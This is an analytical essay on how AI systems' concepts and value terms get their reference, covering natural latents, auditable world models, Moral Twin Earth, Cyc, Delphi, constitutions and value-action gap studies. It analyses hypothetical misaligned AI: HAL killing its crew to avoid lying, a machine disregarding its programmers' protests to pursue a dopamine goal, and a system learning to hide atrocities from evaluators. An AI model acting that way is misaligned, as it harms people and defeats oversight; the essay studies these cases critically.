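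Tests such as "diamonds scratch glass" also require "glass" and "scratch" to keep their reference, which is most likely if sensors or human examples connect those words to the world. A knowledge base would therefore be more useful for checking a proposed translation than for producing one. It would work best if the system replaced only part of its world model at a time.

### Natural latents

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when a translation must exist between two agents' hidden variables. They imagine that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different hidden variables. Alice wants a variable, Λ, that Bob could work out from his own, whatever his is. Wentworth and Lorell assume that each agent's hidden variable fully explains the connection between X₁ and X₂.

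Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- *Mediation.* Once Λ is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
- *Redundancy.* Either observation alone is enough to determine Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

Their standard example is a gas whose temperature has evened out. Measuring the temperature in either of two separate regions gives nearly the same result, so redundancy holds. Once the temperature is known, the exact positions of the molecules in one region give almost no information about those in the other, so mediation holds. The species of a tree may work similarly for leaves from two branches. Either leaf is enough to identify the species, but the leaves also share the tree's age and soil, so mediation holds only roughly.

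Wentworth and Lorell proved that if Alice's variable Λ meets both conditions, Bob's variable determines it. X₁ and X₂ each carry the value of Λ, and Bob's variable explains everything they have in common, so it must contain that value too. This guarantee depends on redundancy. Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his variable, since each trivially explains the connection between the two, so Alice's variable has to be something he could work out from either.

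The result also holds approximately. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and records which side came up more often in each. The batches usually agree unless the coin is almost fair. Wentworth and Lorell calculated that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first batch, compared with one bit for a single fair coin flip.

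This is encouraging for de Blanc's first example, because temperature is one of the concepts that should carry over to a new physics. But the theorem applies only where both agents make the same predictions about the same observations. In the town where every tall green object is a tree, two robots could make the same predictions even if one tracked trees and the other tracked tall green objects. The theorem doesn't imply that they would agree about a cactus.

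Not every concept has a corresponding natural latent. Where one does exist, the theorem guarantees that a translation is possible but doesn't specify it. Wentworth and Lorell note that people would still have to do the hard work of finding out which words refer to natural latents, and over which parts of the world. A knowledge base might help with this by suggesting names for variables that someone has already found.

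### World models that people can read and audit

The 2025 post *Research Agenda* describes a plan to use this work to build a readable world model from scratch, by compressing a large and varied collection of data into the shortest possible description in a language people understand, such as Python. If the world has a layered structure, with tissues made of cells and nations made of people, the shortest description should use that structure, because stating a regularity once takes less space than repeating it.

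The post also says that if the best concepts are alien to people, the process would have to define them in the readable language it started with. It predicts that the shortest definitions would form a chain of simple steps that people could learn one at a time, as they learn new physics from a textbook. It cites human world models as evidence that useful, understandable ones can exist.

Much of this is still speculative. The post divides the task into three parts. It describes the theory of learning abstractions as well developed, but offers no formal account yet of recognizing the same abstraction in new data, and only preliminary ideas for assembling suitable datasets. Even if all three parts succeeded, Byrnes's question about labels would remain. A short Python definition could describe a variable exactly without showing a reader that it stands for friendship.

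Readable world models are central to proposals for "guaranteed safe" AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) combines a world model, which predicts the effects of an AI system's outputs, with a safety specification stated in the model's terms. A verifier provides a quantitative guarantee of how far the system meets the specification. The proposal ranks world models by how much assurance they give. Level 0 has no explicit model, while level 3 has a model of causes and their probabilities that human experts have fully audited and that machine learning may have helped to produce.

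The objection is that such an audit assumes correct reference. Suppose a specification requires a robot arm to stay still while a person is within a metre of it. The auditors agree with every sentence about the term "person", and the verifier completes its proof. If the robot's camera software classifies a worker crouching behind a crate as furniture, the proof remains valid, but the arm can still hit the worker. The auditors checked what the model contains about people, but not whether the robot's term "person" refers to them.

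*World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) accepts something close to this for world models written as programs. A proof can show that such a program follows the declared rules exactly, so any remaining error is in the specification or in perception, which the paper calls "the symbol-grounding boundary". *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, concludes that accurate predictions aren't enough to establish safety, because errors can also enter through observations, memory or the way a system carries out its plans.

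Supporters could reply that a good world model would include the camera and its error rate. This would help, but somebody would have to measure that rate by comparing the robot's classifications with actual people. In a factory, an inspector can do that by walking around the arm and watching the robot's display. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* acknowledges that people may be unable to build accurate enough models of human users, the world economy or sensitive ecosystems by hand. Machine learning would then have to supply much of the model, and the auditors would need to find out what its parts stand for before they could judge whether its sentences were true.

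## Whether value terms can be fixed in the same way

An inspector can check how a robot uses the term "person" by looking at who is standing near it, but nobody can check "this human is enjoying a worthwhile life" that way. Armstrong's main question was whether this sentence could be restricted as tightly as "Bill Clinton was stuck up a tree".

### Five axioms for a worthwhile life

The meaning of the sentence about Clinton is fairly easy to restrict. Photographs can tie "Bill Clinton" to one man and "tree" to trees. An axiom can add that someone stuck in a place can't leave it without help. "Up a tree" can also mean "in difficulty", but an axiom that anyone up a tree is above the ground excludes that reading. A few borderline cases remain, such as a man who could climb down but is too frightened to try. They are rare, and a person standing under the tree could usually settle them.

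For the other sentence, suppose that every other term in the knowledge base already refers to what its writers intended, so that only "worthwhile life" is open. Five plausible axioms are:

1. Anyone with a worthwhile life is conscious for much of it.
2. They are content more often than not.
3. They love some people, who love them in return.
4. They have goals and achieve some of them.
5. They are rarely in severe pain.

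In a hypothetical clinic, patients take a drug every morning. It keeps them alert, cheerful and free of pain, makes them love one another, and gives them a strong desire to sort buttons by colour. They sort buttons all day for forty years. Their lives meet all five conditions, but few people who accept the axioms would call these lives worthwhile.

The axioms give only necessary conditions, so "worthwhile life" could apply to everyone who meets them, to everyone except the patients, or to the patients alone. Someone might add a sixth axiom, that nobody whose contentment depends on a drug has a worthwhile life. This excludes the clinic's patients, but it also excludes a teacher whose antidepressants let her enjoy her work and her family. It doesn't exclude patients at a second clinic that uses electrodes, or children whom a school trains from birth to want only buttons. An axiom against all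 desires instilled by other people would exclude too much, because parents instil many of their children's desires.

A better repair is to require that nobody has manipulated the person into wanting what they want. This excludes both clinics and the school but keeps the teacher. But "manipulate" is a value term too. To distinguish manipulating a child from educating one, somebody has to judge which ways of influencing children are acceptable. Axioms for "manipulate" would probably mention harm, respect or the child's interests, and those terms would need axioms too. The result resembles a set of circular dictionary definitions, which don't help a reader who knows none of the words.

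One example can't prove that every list of axioms would fail. A long enough list might exclude every strange case anyone has thought of, which might be good enough for a system that only describes people's lives.

### Ambiguity in a goal

A term needs a more precise definition when it sets a goal than when it describes a situation. Suppose people intended "worthwhile life" to cover 999 of every 1,000 situations that satisfy the axioms. A system that uses the term to describe situations as they arise will rarely be wrong. But if its goal is to produce worthwhile lives as cheaply as possible, it chooses the situations itself, and it will choose the clinic if the clinic costs least.

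Searching more plans makes this problem worse. If the unintended plans always take the least effort, the system picks one whenever its search includes one. For k plans drawn at random, the chance that at least one is unintended is 1 − 0.999ᵏ.

| Plans considered | Chance of choosing an unintended one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 per cent |
| 100 | 9.5 per cent |
| 1,000 | 63 per cent |
| 5,000 | 99 per cent |

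The axioms list features that usually accompany a worthwhile life, and it is often realistic to assume that producing those features alone takes less effort than producing everything that normally comes with them. *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* makes the general point with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it. The post argues that an approximate statement of human values is "almost never good enough" as a target, and has to be quite close to those values before optimizing it is a good idea.

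### Smiling faces

A dispute about this began in 2001, when the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed building machines that learn to recognize happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Designers would then use what these machines had learned as the basic values of more intelligent machines. Yudkowsky objected that such a system might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied that a superintelligent machine would recognize human expressions better than people do, so it would not mistake tiny pictures for them.

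In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky answered that the training examples don't determine which classification is correct. Suppose people label three smiles as positive, and some frowns, cats and boats as negative. One rule that fits these labels counts a molecular smiley face as a smile, and another doesn't. There are vastly more such rules than examples. There are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible black-and-white images of 256 by 256 pixels, and 2 to the power of that number ways to sort them into two groups. The rule the system adopts depends on how it generalizes.

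Yudkowsky thought that the right classification depends on what people want it for. Someone sorting paintings would say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, although the portrait is only paint. Hibbard found it obvious that molecular smiley faces aren't smiles because he knew he didn't want a machine to make them. Without noticing, he used his own values to draw the boundary from which the machine was supposed to learn those values. Even a perfect classifier of human smiles would not have been enough, because a powerful system could force people's faces into permanent smiles.

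In response to the post, Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, agreed that smiling faces were too shallow a goal but argued that intelligence requires deep and reliable abstractions, so a superintelligent machine wouldn't confuse smiling faces with happy people by accident. Yudkowsky replied that the machine would know the two were different but still not know which cases to count as positive. An apple is a red thing, a product of evolution and an economic good, and no single deep abstraction is the right one for classifying it. Another commenter found the smiley faces far-fetched and suggested a different example, a drug in the water supply that would make everyone content in a highly undesirable way.

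Legg was probably right that a machine able to rearrange matter on that scale could tell a smile from a happy person. But another commenter linked to a post whose title describes the remaining problem, "The genie knows, but doesn't care". A system could have an accurate concept of a worthwhile life in its world model while its goal remained attached to the five axioms, so its designers would still have to connect the goal to the better concept.

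### The pointers problem

Designers could instead have the system learn what people value. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) describes the standard form of this idea. A function V gives the value a person places on each outcome. The AI system infers V from the person's behaviour and tries to maximize its own version, V′. One obstacle, which the paper calls the underdetermination problem, is that the same behaviour is consistent with many possible values.

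Wentworth, in *The Pointers Problem*, argues that the inputs to such a function cause a further difficulty. People mostly don't value patterns of light on their eyes. They value trees, friends and the happiness of strangers, all of which they infer from what they see and hear. Statisticians call such inferred quantities latent variables. In Wentworth's simplified picture, a person chooses the action a that maximizes

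E[u(X) | do(a)],

where X stands for the variables in the person's own world model, u says how much they value each state of those variables, and do(a) means performing the action. E is the person's estimate, which may be wrong.

A system that relies on what people tell it may end up making the world look better to them instead of improving it. Wentworth imagines one that shows a person pictures from possible futures and asks for a ranking. The person ranks a future low if its pictures include news photographs of mass graves, but no lower than a peaceful one if the killings don't appear in the pictures. The system may then learn to rank futures higher when mass killings stay out of the news. Observing people's choices doesn't always show how much they care about something either, because they can care about strangers whom none of their choices will ever affect.

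An instruction to improve the actual state of whatever people value may refer to things that don't exist. For example, some people value the happiness of ghosts, and if there are no ghosts, no state of the world corresponds to it. If the system uses the person's world model, it may predict badly, and if it uses its own, the things the person values may not appear there. This is the same problem as an ontological crisis, except that the old model belongs to someone else.

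Wentworth concludes that the conceptual difficulty lies in the pointers, meaning the links from people's concepts to the world, and not in the values. He is more optimistic about "tree", because even an alien could notice that examining one tree gives information about others. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* claims that researchers who could read and edit a system's world model could solve the problem by attaching the system's goal directly to the right concept.

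On this account, the reference of a value term depends on that of many other terms. An error in "friend", "goal" or "pain", for example, can change which lives "worthwhile life" picks out. A knowledge base would therefore have to get many ordinary terms right first. But this can't be the only difficulty, because in the clinic example the reference of "worthwhile life" was still open even though every other term already had its intended reference.

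### Moral Twin Earth

Value terms may get their reference as "water" does, from what has caused people to use them, in which case they don't need definitions. The philosopher Richard Boyd defended a view like this, in which a term refers to a kind of thing if causal mechanisms tend, over time, to make what people say with the term approximately true of that kind. For example, people might learn from experience what helps human beings flourish and gradually correct what they call "good" to match.

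Horgan and Timmons (1996), in *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step*, argue against this view. They refer to a thought experiment from their earlier work, Moral Twin Earth, which adapts Putnam's story about water. The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that a moral word refers to the one natural property that causally regulates how people use it.
2. On Earth, the property that regulates "right" could be one that a consequentialist theory describes, which judges actions by their results. On a similar planet, Moral Twin Earth, it could be one that a deontological theory describes, which judges actions by duties.
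3. "Right" would then refer to different properties on the two planets and differ in meaning, as "water" does on Earth and Twin Earth.
4. But if people from the two planets met, they would translate each other's moral words and argue about morality. If one said that killing a person to save five was right and the other denied it, they would be disagreeing.
5. If their words had different meanings, they would not be disagreeing. They would be like two people who seem to argue about whether "the president" is a crook but have different countries in mind.
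6. The supposition in step 1 is therefore false.

The argument depends most on step 4, which rests on an intuition about what people would naturally say. Horgan and Timmons treat such intuitions as evidence that could be mistaken. According to *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, defenders of views like Boyd's usually either try to explain the intuition away or develop an account of moral language that avoids the problem. Jorn Sonderholm tried to explain it away in 2013, and Horgan and Timmons replied in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*.

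Sinhababu's *One-Person Moral Twin Earth Cases* (2018) offers a version of the argument that needs only one person. You are recovering from a spaceship crash and don't know which planet you came from. A nurse tells you that you are from C-Earth, where aggregate happiness regulates moral concepts, and that the crash must have scrambled your moral judgement. Pushing a man off a bridge still seems wrong to you, even though it would be right by C-Earth's standard. The nurse's report doesn't seem to settle whether pushing him is wrong, although it would settle what your word "water" refers to. *The Intrapersonal Normative Twin Earth Argument* also applies the argument within one person.

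These cases make a simple causal account of moral words hard to accept, but moral words may still work like "water" in some ways. *Good on Twin Earth* (2014) argues that moral words resist definition as natural-kind words do, although it denies that they are natural-kind words. It holds that we have to discover whether a proposed definition of a moral term is correct, and that neither current use nor anyone's decision can settle the question.

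If Boyd was right, the constant for "good" in a knowledge base would refer to whatever property regulated its writers' use of the word. The axioms would be claims about that property, and some could be false without changing what the constant refers to. But writers from Earth and Moral Twin Earth would produce knowledge bases that used the same name for different properties. A system that merged them would find contradictions where, on this view, there was no disagreement. Under the account in *Good on Twin Earth*, writers also could not fix "good" by stipulating a definition, because the definition could be wrong.

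### Reference from a term's role in decisions

Some philosophers explain the disagreement in step 4 by how people use moral words. On both planets, people use "right" and "wrong" to decide how to act and whom to blame. If this role fixes reference, the words refer to the same property on both planets, whatever their users believe about it. Ralph Wedgwood's first suggestion for the role of "wrong" was that judging an act wrong leads a person to judge that not doing it is better, all things considered.

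Williams, in *Normative Reference Magnets*, tries to explain how a role could do this, using a link to blame. His character Sally judges that Harry's cheating was "W" and blames him for it. She judges that his tactical voting was not W, and doesn't blame him for that. Williams's argument that W must refer to wrongness has three parts:

- The correct interpretation of a person's thoughts is the one on which they respond best to good reasons.
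- For Sally, this means the interpretation that makes the link between her W-judgements and her blame most reasonable.
- A person who responds well to reasons blames people directly for acts they judge wrong and unexcused, and not directly for any feature that doesn't entail wrongness. They also withhold blame when they judge that an act was not wrong.

Williams assumes, for illustration, that wrongness consists in violating Kant's categorical imperative. W would then refer to that property even if Sally were a convinced utilitarian, and she would have false beliefs about wrongness. If W referred instead to failing to maximize pleasure, Sally would be blaming Harry for something that doesn't by itself justify blame.

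Williams also explains why Lewis's natural classes would not fix the reference of moral terms correctly. Imagine a community of egoists who think that acts are wrong when they fail to maximize the agent's own interests. Maximizing self-interest might be a basic property in economics or psychology, and so as natural as any moral property, and it fits what the egoists say better than a moral property does. Their word "wrong" would then refer to acting against one's own interests, which would make their view true even though it seems mistaken.

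The weakness of Williams's account is that it assumes there are facts about what anyone has good reason to blame people for, independent of their aims. A person who doubts such facts exist won't accept the third part of the argument. Williams recognizes this and says opponents can instead treat his conclusion as a reason to reject his theory of interpretation.

Matti Eklund raises a related doubt about how much this approach can assume. Schroeter and Schroeter (2021) discuss his description of "ardent realism", the view that reality itself favours some ways of valuing actions over others. An ardent realist holds that two communities with incompatible moral frameworks can't both be right. Eklund argues that this commits the realist to the thesis that a word's role fixes its reference. Otherwise, the communities could use words with the same role for different properties, and each could be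 right about its own property. Nothing would then make one community's way of deciding better than the other's. This argument shows that ardent realists need the thesis, but not that it is true.

On the role view, the number of axioms a knowledge base has about "wrong" is almost irrelevant. If a system stores a million of them but uses them only to answer questions, its term lacks the role, and it can refer to wrongness only by borrowing reference from the people who wrote the axioms. A system with few axioms may still have a term with the role Wedgwood described if it avoids whatever it classifies as wrong. Williams's version also requires the system to blame people.

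But reference of this kind offers little protection. Sally's "W" refers to wrongness even if most of her moral beliefs are false, and the same could be true of a machine. It might confidently do terrible things even though its term "wrong" referred to what people hoped it would.

### Whose axioms

Horgan and Timmons also consider a method very close to Armstrong's proposal. It extends the way that Lewis's detective named Jack and Jill, and the philosopher Peter Railton tentatively explored it for the word "rational". One combines everything people accept about right and good into a single sentence, T(right, good, o₁, …, oₘ), where the o's are non-moral terms that already refer. One then replaces the moral words with variables. "Right" and "good" refer to the properties X and Y that make

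T(X, Y, o₁, …, oₘ)

true, provided that exactly one pair does.

The result depends on what goes into T. T might contain only platitudes such as that an act is permissible if it isn't wrong, and that similar acts in similar circumstances deserve the same verdict. If there are ten kinds of act, all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways of dividing them into wrong and permissible would then fit T. Horgan and Timmons accept that there are more substantial platitudes, such as that right acts express equal concern and respect, but they think that even all the platitudes together leave the reference of moral words open.

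A complete moral theory could fix the meaning of value terms. For example, it could define an act as right exactly when no alternative would produce more happiness. But anyone who rejects that theory would then be using "right" with a different meaning, so they couldn't disagree with it. Horgan and Timmons call this chauvinism, because it makes one group's moral standards part of what the word means.

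Anyone building a knowledge base would face this choice in practice, for example when deciding whether to enter "a government may tax people to pay for schools" as an axiom. Putnam once described a colleague who thought it morally wrong for governments to spend money on welfare, including public schools. Horgan and Timmons identify the colleague as Robert Nozick. Putnam thought this view gave property rights too much weight. Both men had considered the question carefully, and Horgan and Timmons doubt that further reflection would have led them to agree.

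Cyc could store both answers, one in a context for Putnam's views and one in a context for Nozick's. This would accurately record what the two men believed. But a system that has to decide whether to fund a school would need to choose between the contexts, and that is the question they disagreed on. If the knowledge base included only what both men accepted, the system would have no answer.

It is also unclear whether "permissible" has a single intended interpretation. If Putnam and Nozick meant the same thing and disagreed about it, there may be one correct interpretation, but at least one of them would sort cases differently from it, so what either man had in mind would be a poor guide to it. If they meant different things, there are two intended interpretations. Horgan and Timmons favour a third possibility, that moral words don't refer to properties in the way realists suppose. Axioms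 would then have no moral property to single out.

One person's use of a value term may be unsettled too. Yudkowsky mentions Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose life support was disputed for years. No set of labelled examples from ancient Greece could have shown whether switching off life support was murder, because nobody there was on life support or had needed to consider the question. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* concedes that people may be too incoherent and philosophically confused for "human values" to stand for anything concrete.

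That post suggests pointing a system at the process by which people work out their values, instead of at the values themselves. A commenter on Wentworth's post made a similar suggestion about ghosts. The commenter argued that people have already valued things that turned out not to exist, and that the system could learn how they would, on reflection, want it to handle such cases.

This seems a better use of written axioms than trying to define a worthwhile life, since it leaves room for people to change their minds. But the axioms would have to specify whose reflection counts and what would corrupt it. Patients at the clinic might sincerely approve of sorting buttons after years of reflection, and a system would need a way to tell that the drug had affected their answer.

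## Written moral knowledge in AI systems, and whether they act on it

Cyc contains at least one axiom about which acts are worse than others, and Lenat thought a machine without it could be deadly. His example was HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that runs a spaceship and kills most of the crew. Lenat wrote the chapter on common sense in *HAL's Legacy*, a 1997 book of essays about the film and artificial intelligence.

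### What HAL lacked

In that chapter, Lenat repeated his case that machines need common sense to understand language. *Birth of a Thinking Machine* (Leitl, 2001) quotes a Los Angeles Times interview in which he applied the idea to HAL's killings. HAL had orders not to lie to the crew, but also had orders to lie to them about the mission. Lenat said nobody had told HAL that killing is worse than lying, "But we've told Cyc."

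The novel gives a similar explanation. According to LIMSWiki's *HAL (robot)*, HAL had a general duty to relay information accurately and special orders to hide the mission's purpose from two of the astronauts. It reasoned that it wouldn't need to lie to a dead crew. In simplified form, it had three plans:

| Plan | Orders broken | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the crew the mission's purpose | 1 | None |
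| Lie to the crew about it | 1 | None |
| Kill the crew | 0 | The whole crew |

If HAL chooses the plan that breaks the fewest orders, it kills the crew. Adding the axiom "killing is worse than lying" to its knowledge base would let HAL answer correctly when asked which is worse, but it would still kill the crew, because the axiom doesn't change how many orders each plan breaks. The axiom helps only if the procedure for choosing plans uses it.

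Part of Lenat's argument is about knowledge. The people who gave the orders assumed the crew would stay alive, and a machine with common sense would know that. It might also think of a fourth plan, such as telling the crew there are things it can't discuss. But "killing is worse than lying" is a priority, and a designer could build it into HAL without any knowledge base, for example by counting each death as 1,000 broken orders.

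Cyc's contexts wouldn't have resolved the conflict either. They can separate claims about vampires in a story from claims about the real world, but HAL's two orders applied to the same conversations with the same people.

### Ontologies of values

Researchers have since built ontologies of values, mostly to help software recognize values in what people write. *That's All Folks* (2023) describes one called ValueNet. One of its modules formalizes Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that groups moral concerns under headings such as care and fairness. Another formalizes Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values. A third covers "folk" values, which the developers took from lists on the web and aligned with the two theories.

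ValueNet represents each value both as a concept that other sentences can describe and as a class of situations. The term "fairness", for instance, would refer to its class of situations, so something has to determine which situations belong to that class. Other modules connect the value terms to natural language so that software can extract moral values from a text. A link from "cheat" to fairness would catch "he cheated the cashier", but it would miss "he kept the extra change" unless someone had provided for that too. ValueNet therefore depends on the meanings of English words, much as Cyc does.

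*Explainable Moral Values* (2024) also classifies values, using a neuro-symbolic approach, which combines neural networks with formal reasoning. Its references include an ethics ontology whose subtitle includes the phrase "a universal moral grammar". Universality is an ambitious goal, given how far Putnam and Nozick disagreed about taxes and schools. Even a perfect classifier wouldn't have saved HAL's crew, because it could have labeled HAL's situation as a conflict between honesty and obedience, but HAL would still have had to choose between them.

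### Delphi and the Commonsense Norm Bank

Delphi, a system from 2021, learned from examples of moral judgements instead of definitions. Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgements about everyday situations, which they assembled from four existing datasets:

| Dataset | What it supplied |
|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | Social norms and common-sense moral judgements |
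| ETHICS (its section on common-sense morality) | Further moral judgements |
| Moral Stories | Judgements in the context of short stories |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | Examples of unjust biases, such as racism and sexism |

Crowd workers made the judgements in all four, and the Norm Bank included them unchanged. A critical response, *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), describes what Delphi had to learn as p(j | s), the probability of a judgement j given a situation s. Suppose seven in ten workers would call it rude to leave a party without saying goodbye, and the rest would call it fine. A model that predicted their judgements perfectly would give "rude" a probability of 0.7, and if it always gave the most likely judgement, it would answer "It's rude."

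The response objects that this works only if the situations are a representative sample of those that call for moral judgement, and that it is unclear how anyone could tell. Some of Delphi's answers suggest that they weren't. Delphi answered "It's bad" to drinking soy milk despite a soy allergy, and "you shouldn't" to drinking coffee as a Mormon. The first answer is medical advice and the second reflects a religious rule, but both count as morality in the Norm Bank.

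These are failures of reference. A doctor could agree that soy milk is bad for the patient, so Delphi's answer is true in one sense. But if "bad" covers whatever is unhealthy, forbidden by a religion or morally wrong, it doesn't refer specifically to what is morally wrong. A robot that blamed people for whatever Delphi labeled bad would blame the patient for drinking soy milk.

Adding millions of similar examples wouldn't fix this, because they would contain the same mixture. It is also somewhat unclear what "wrong" was meant to refer to. Jiang and colleagues call the judgements "descriptive", which suggests that the judgements record what people think. If Delphi's "wrong" refers to whatever crowd workers disapprove of, the workers can't be mistaken about what is wrong, although Delphi can misjudge what they disapprove of.

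Delphi only answered questions, so it couldn't show whether a machine would act on what it had learned. General-purpose language models have since taken over its task, answering moral questions along with everything else people ask them.

### Constitutions and model specifications

Companies that develop language models now write documents describing how a model should behave, and train the model to follow them. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI's Model Spec are both written in ordinary prose.

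McDermott's trick of renaming terms shows how much a constitution differs from a knowledge base. Replacing "harm" with G1073 throughout a set of axioms doesn't change the conclusions an inference engine derives, apart from the new name. In a constitution, the same change turns the instruction into "avoid causing G1073", and the model loses most of the guidance. The document works only because the model has already learned the word "harm" from human text.

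Armstrong proposed using written sentences to settle what terms refer to. A constitution uses sentences to set priorities, and relies on whatever reference, if any, a language model's words already have. This makes it much shorter than a knowledge base would have to be. For example, a model given the instruction "don't reveal private medical information" will probably interpret it as allowing a clinic to tell a patient his own test results. Cyc's writers would have to enter that exception, or a general rule that implied it.

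The disadvantage is that people can inspect only part of what guides the model. They can read the sentence about medical information, but they can't see every case in which the model would apply it. Two models trained on the same document might interpret it differently because the rest of their training texts differed.

Training can reward what a model does as well as what it says about right and wrong. Training on a constitution that ranked killing as worse than lying could therefore have changed HAL's choices, which the axiom alone could not have done. Developers would have to test whether the training worked, since a model might learn to recite a ranking without following it.

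### Whether a machine that understands would obey

An older dispute concerned a machine much like a knowledge base with a goal attached. In one scenario, a superintelligent machine whose goal is to maximize human pleasure puts everyone on an intravenous drip of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward. Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, argued that this scenario contradicts itself, because a machine that nobody could stop would have to be extremely intelligent, yet it would also have to believe that kindness might mean forcing people into something they violently opposed.

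Loosemore thought that such stories assume a particular design, which he called Canonical Logical AI. The machine's basic symbols correspond clearly to things in the world, and logic combines them into propositions. A goal system then chooses whatever has the highest expected utility. Without the goal system, this would describe Cyc fairly well. His argument against the scenario was roughly:

1. The machine would have to trust its conclusions even when its programmers told it that they were wrong. Loosemore called this the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility.
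2. An intelligent machine would know that it makes mistakes. Its probabilities may be wrong, it has to cut its searches short, and some of its abstract terms have no clear reference. It might reason about "infelicity", for instance, without being sure that it could point to one.
3. A machine that knew this and still acted as if it were infallible would contradict itself.

He expected such a machine to notice the contradiction and redesign itself to weigh many weak constraints at once, as he thought human minds do.

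The second step is right, and it applies to any system that takes its value terms from axioms. But the third step doesn't follow, because the machine may accept that its programmers made a mistake without having a reason to correct it. Suppose its goal system measures pleasure by dopamine, and gives the drip a score of 100 and ordinary life a score of 60. The programmers protest, and the machine lowers its estimate of the probability that they want the drip from 50 to 1 per cent. Neither score depends on what the programmers want, so both stay the same and the machine still chooses the drip.

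A participant in *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, an online discussion of Loosemore's claim, answered on Yudkowsky's behalf that the machine would listen to its programmers' protests and understand that they now regarded the goal as a mistake. But it wouldn't care, the participant said, because they hadn't programmed it to want what they wanted.

Rob Bensinger, who worked with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had answered an earlier version of Loosemore's argument in the same way. In a passage quoted in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023), he added that programmers write a machine's goal before the machine can understand human values, and that their imperfect understanding continues to guide it after it understands those values better than they do. They could include an instruction to switch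 to better values later, he wrote, but they would have to write that in code too, and nothing in the machine would interpret what they meant.

Loosemore favoured separate code that would check the machine's plans against what its programmers said they intended. Yudkowsky thought this was an extremely good idea, but warned that a machine told to satisfy its programmers might rewire their brains so that they approved. Loosemore replied that a machine required to ask first would ask before rewiring their brains. He is right if the machine must ask before every action, but not if the programmers' approval is just one more thing to maximize.

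Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* illustrates the second case with an imaginary device that resets time until events match its user's wish. The device has a Regret Button and strongly avoids futures in which the user presses it. In one future, a burning beam crushes the user as he reaches for the button. Because he never pressed it, the device does not reset time.

### What language models changed

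In these examples, programmers write the goal in code, separately from whatever the machine understands. People can instruct a language model in the same language from which it learned what they care about. In October 2023, Barnett argued that this should make MIRI's researchers somewhat more optimistic. He agreed that they had never expected a superintelligence to misunderstand human values, but he thought that the debate had run together three different achievements:

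- The system understands what people value, though it might lie about it or stay silent.
- People can consult the system to find out how good an outcome is, and its answers are about as reliable as an ordinary person's.
- The system's own choices aim at those outcomes.

Barnett thought that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, was close to the second achievement, at least in text. He didn't claim that it had reached the third.

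He cited older writings to show that MIRI had expected the second to be difficult too. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, someone wishes for his mother to be far from the centre of a burning building, and the wish comes true in a way that kills her. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares of MIRI used the *Fantasia* scene where Mickey Mouse tells a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. A MIRI research agenda from the same year called it "implausible if not impossible" to write out everything an operator intends in machine-readable form, even for simple tasks.

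GPT-4 handled examples like these well. It would probably also have rejected the clinic where patients sort buttons, even though nobody had written an axiom against it. So Barnett seems right that people can get usable moral judgements from a machine without first defining their values.

In the discussion that followed, Yudkowsky replied that the main problem had always been getting human values into a machine's preferences, not its predictions, and that better predictions helped with this only a little. Another critic observed that "phone a random person and ask what's good" is also a short instruction that gives access to human judgement, yet nobody thinks it solves the problem. A third participant thought that Barnett used "human values" to mean roughly what people say when asked, while MIRI used it to mean what they would conclude after ideal reflection.

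Part of the dispute was about who had said what, but Barnett thought it mattered much more whether the current arguments are right. That depends a lot on how hard a system searches for high-scoring outcomes. A rare misjudgement hardly matters to people who ask a model for advice, but a planner that searches thousands of plans for the highest score will probably find one that was misjudged, as with the five axioms for a worthwhile life. Barnett accepted in the discussion that extreme optimization of a human-level description of values could expose strange errors.

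*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that developers can aim for systems that follow instructions safely rather than ones that optimize hard for a long-term goal, which leaves more room for error in a system's motives. This is a good reason not to treat every imperfect value as a catastrophe. But it doesn't help if somebody builds a system that optimizes hard for a long-term goal anyway, and following instructions safely still requires a model to act on what it has understood.

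A year later, Barnett restated his claim in terms of behaviour. He wrote that language models usually do what their users mean, instead of taking an instruction literally and pursuing it to an extreme. Experiments can test this claim because it concerns what models do as well as what they know.

### Comparing stated values with actions

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which their choices show. Someone may say they prefer healthy food and then buy crisps. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies the distinction to language models. A model's stated preferences are the principles it gives in answer to general questions, and its revealed preferences are the patterns in its decisions about concrete situations.

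In *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025), Shen, Clark and Mitra asked six models about their values, then examined which actions each model favoured in situations from different cultures and areas of social life. They measured how often the actions matched the stated values and how far the two differed. The gaps were substantial and varied by value, culture and topic. Some of this variation may be reasonable, since a person who values honesty may still keep quiet about a surprise party.

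*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) tested whether reasoning before acting closes the gap between models' stated values and their behaviour, using 4,941 scenarios from five domains. In separate tasks, models stated their values, reasoned about a situation and wrote what somebody would say in it. The dialogue often failed to match the values, even when the models reasoned explicitly. The paper calls this "pseudo-deliberation" because the reasoning looks principled but the behaviour doesn't follow from it.

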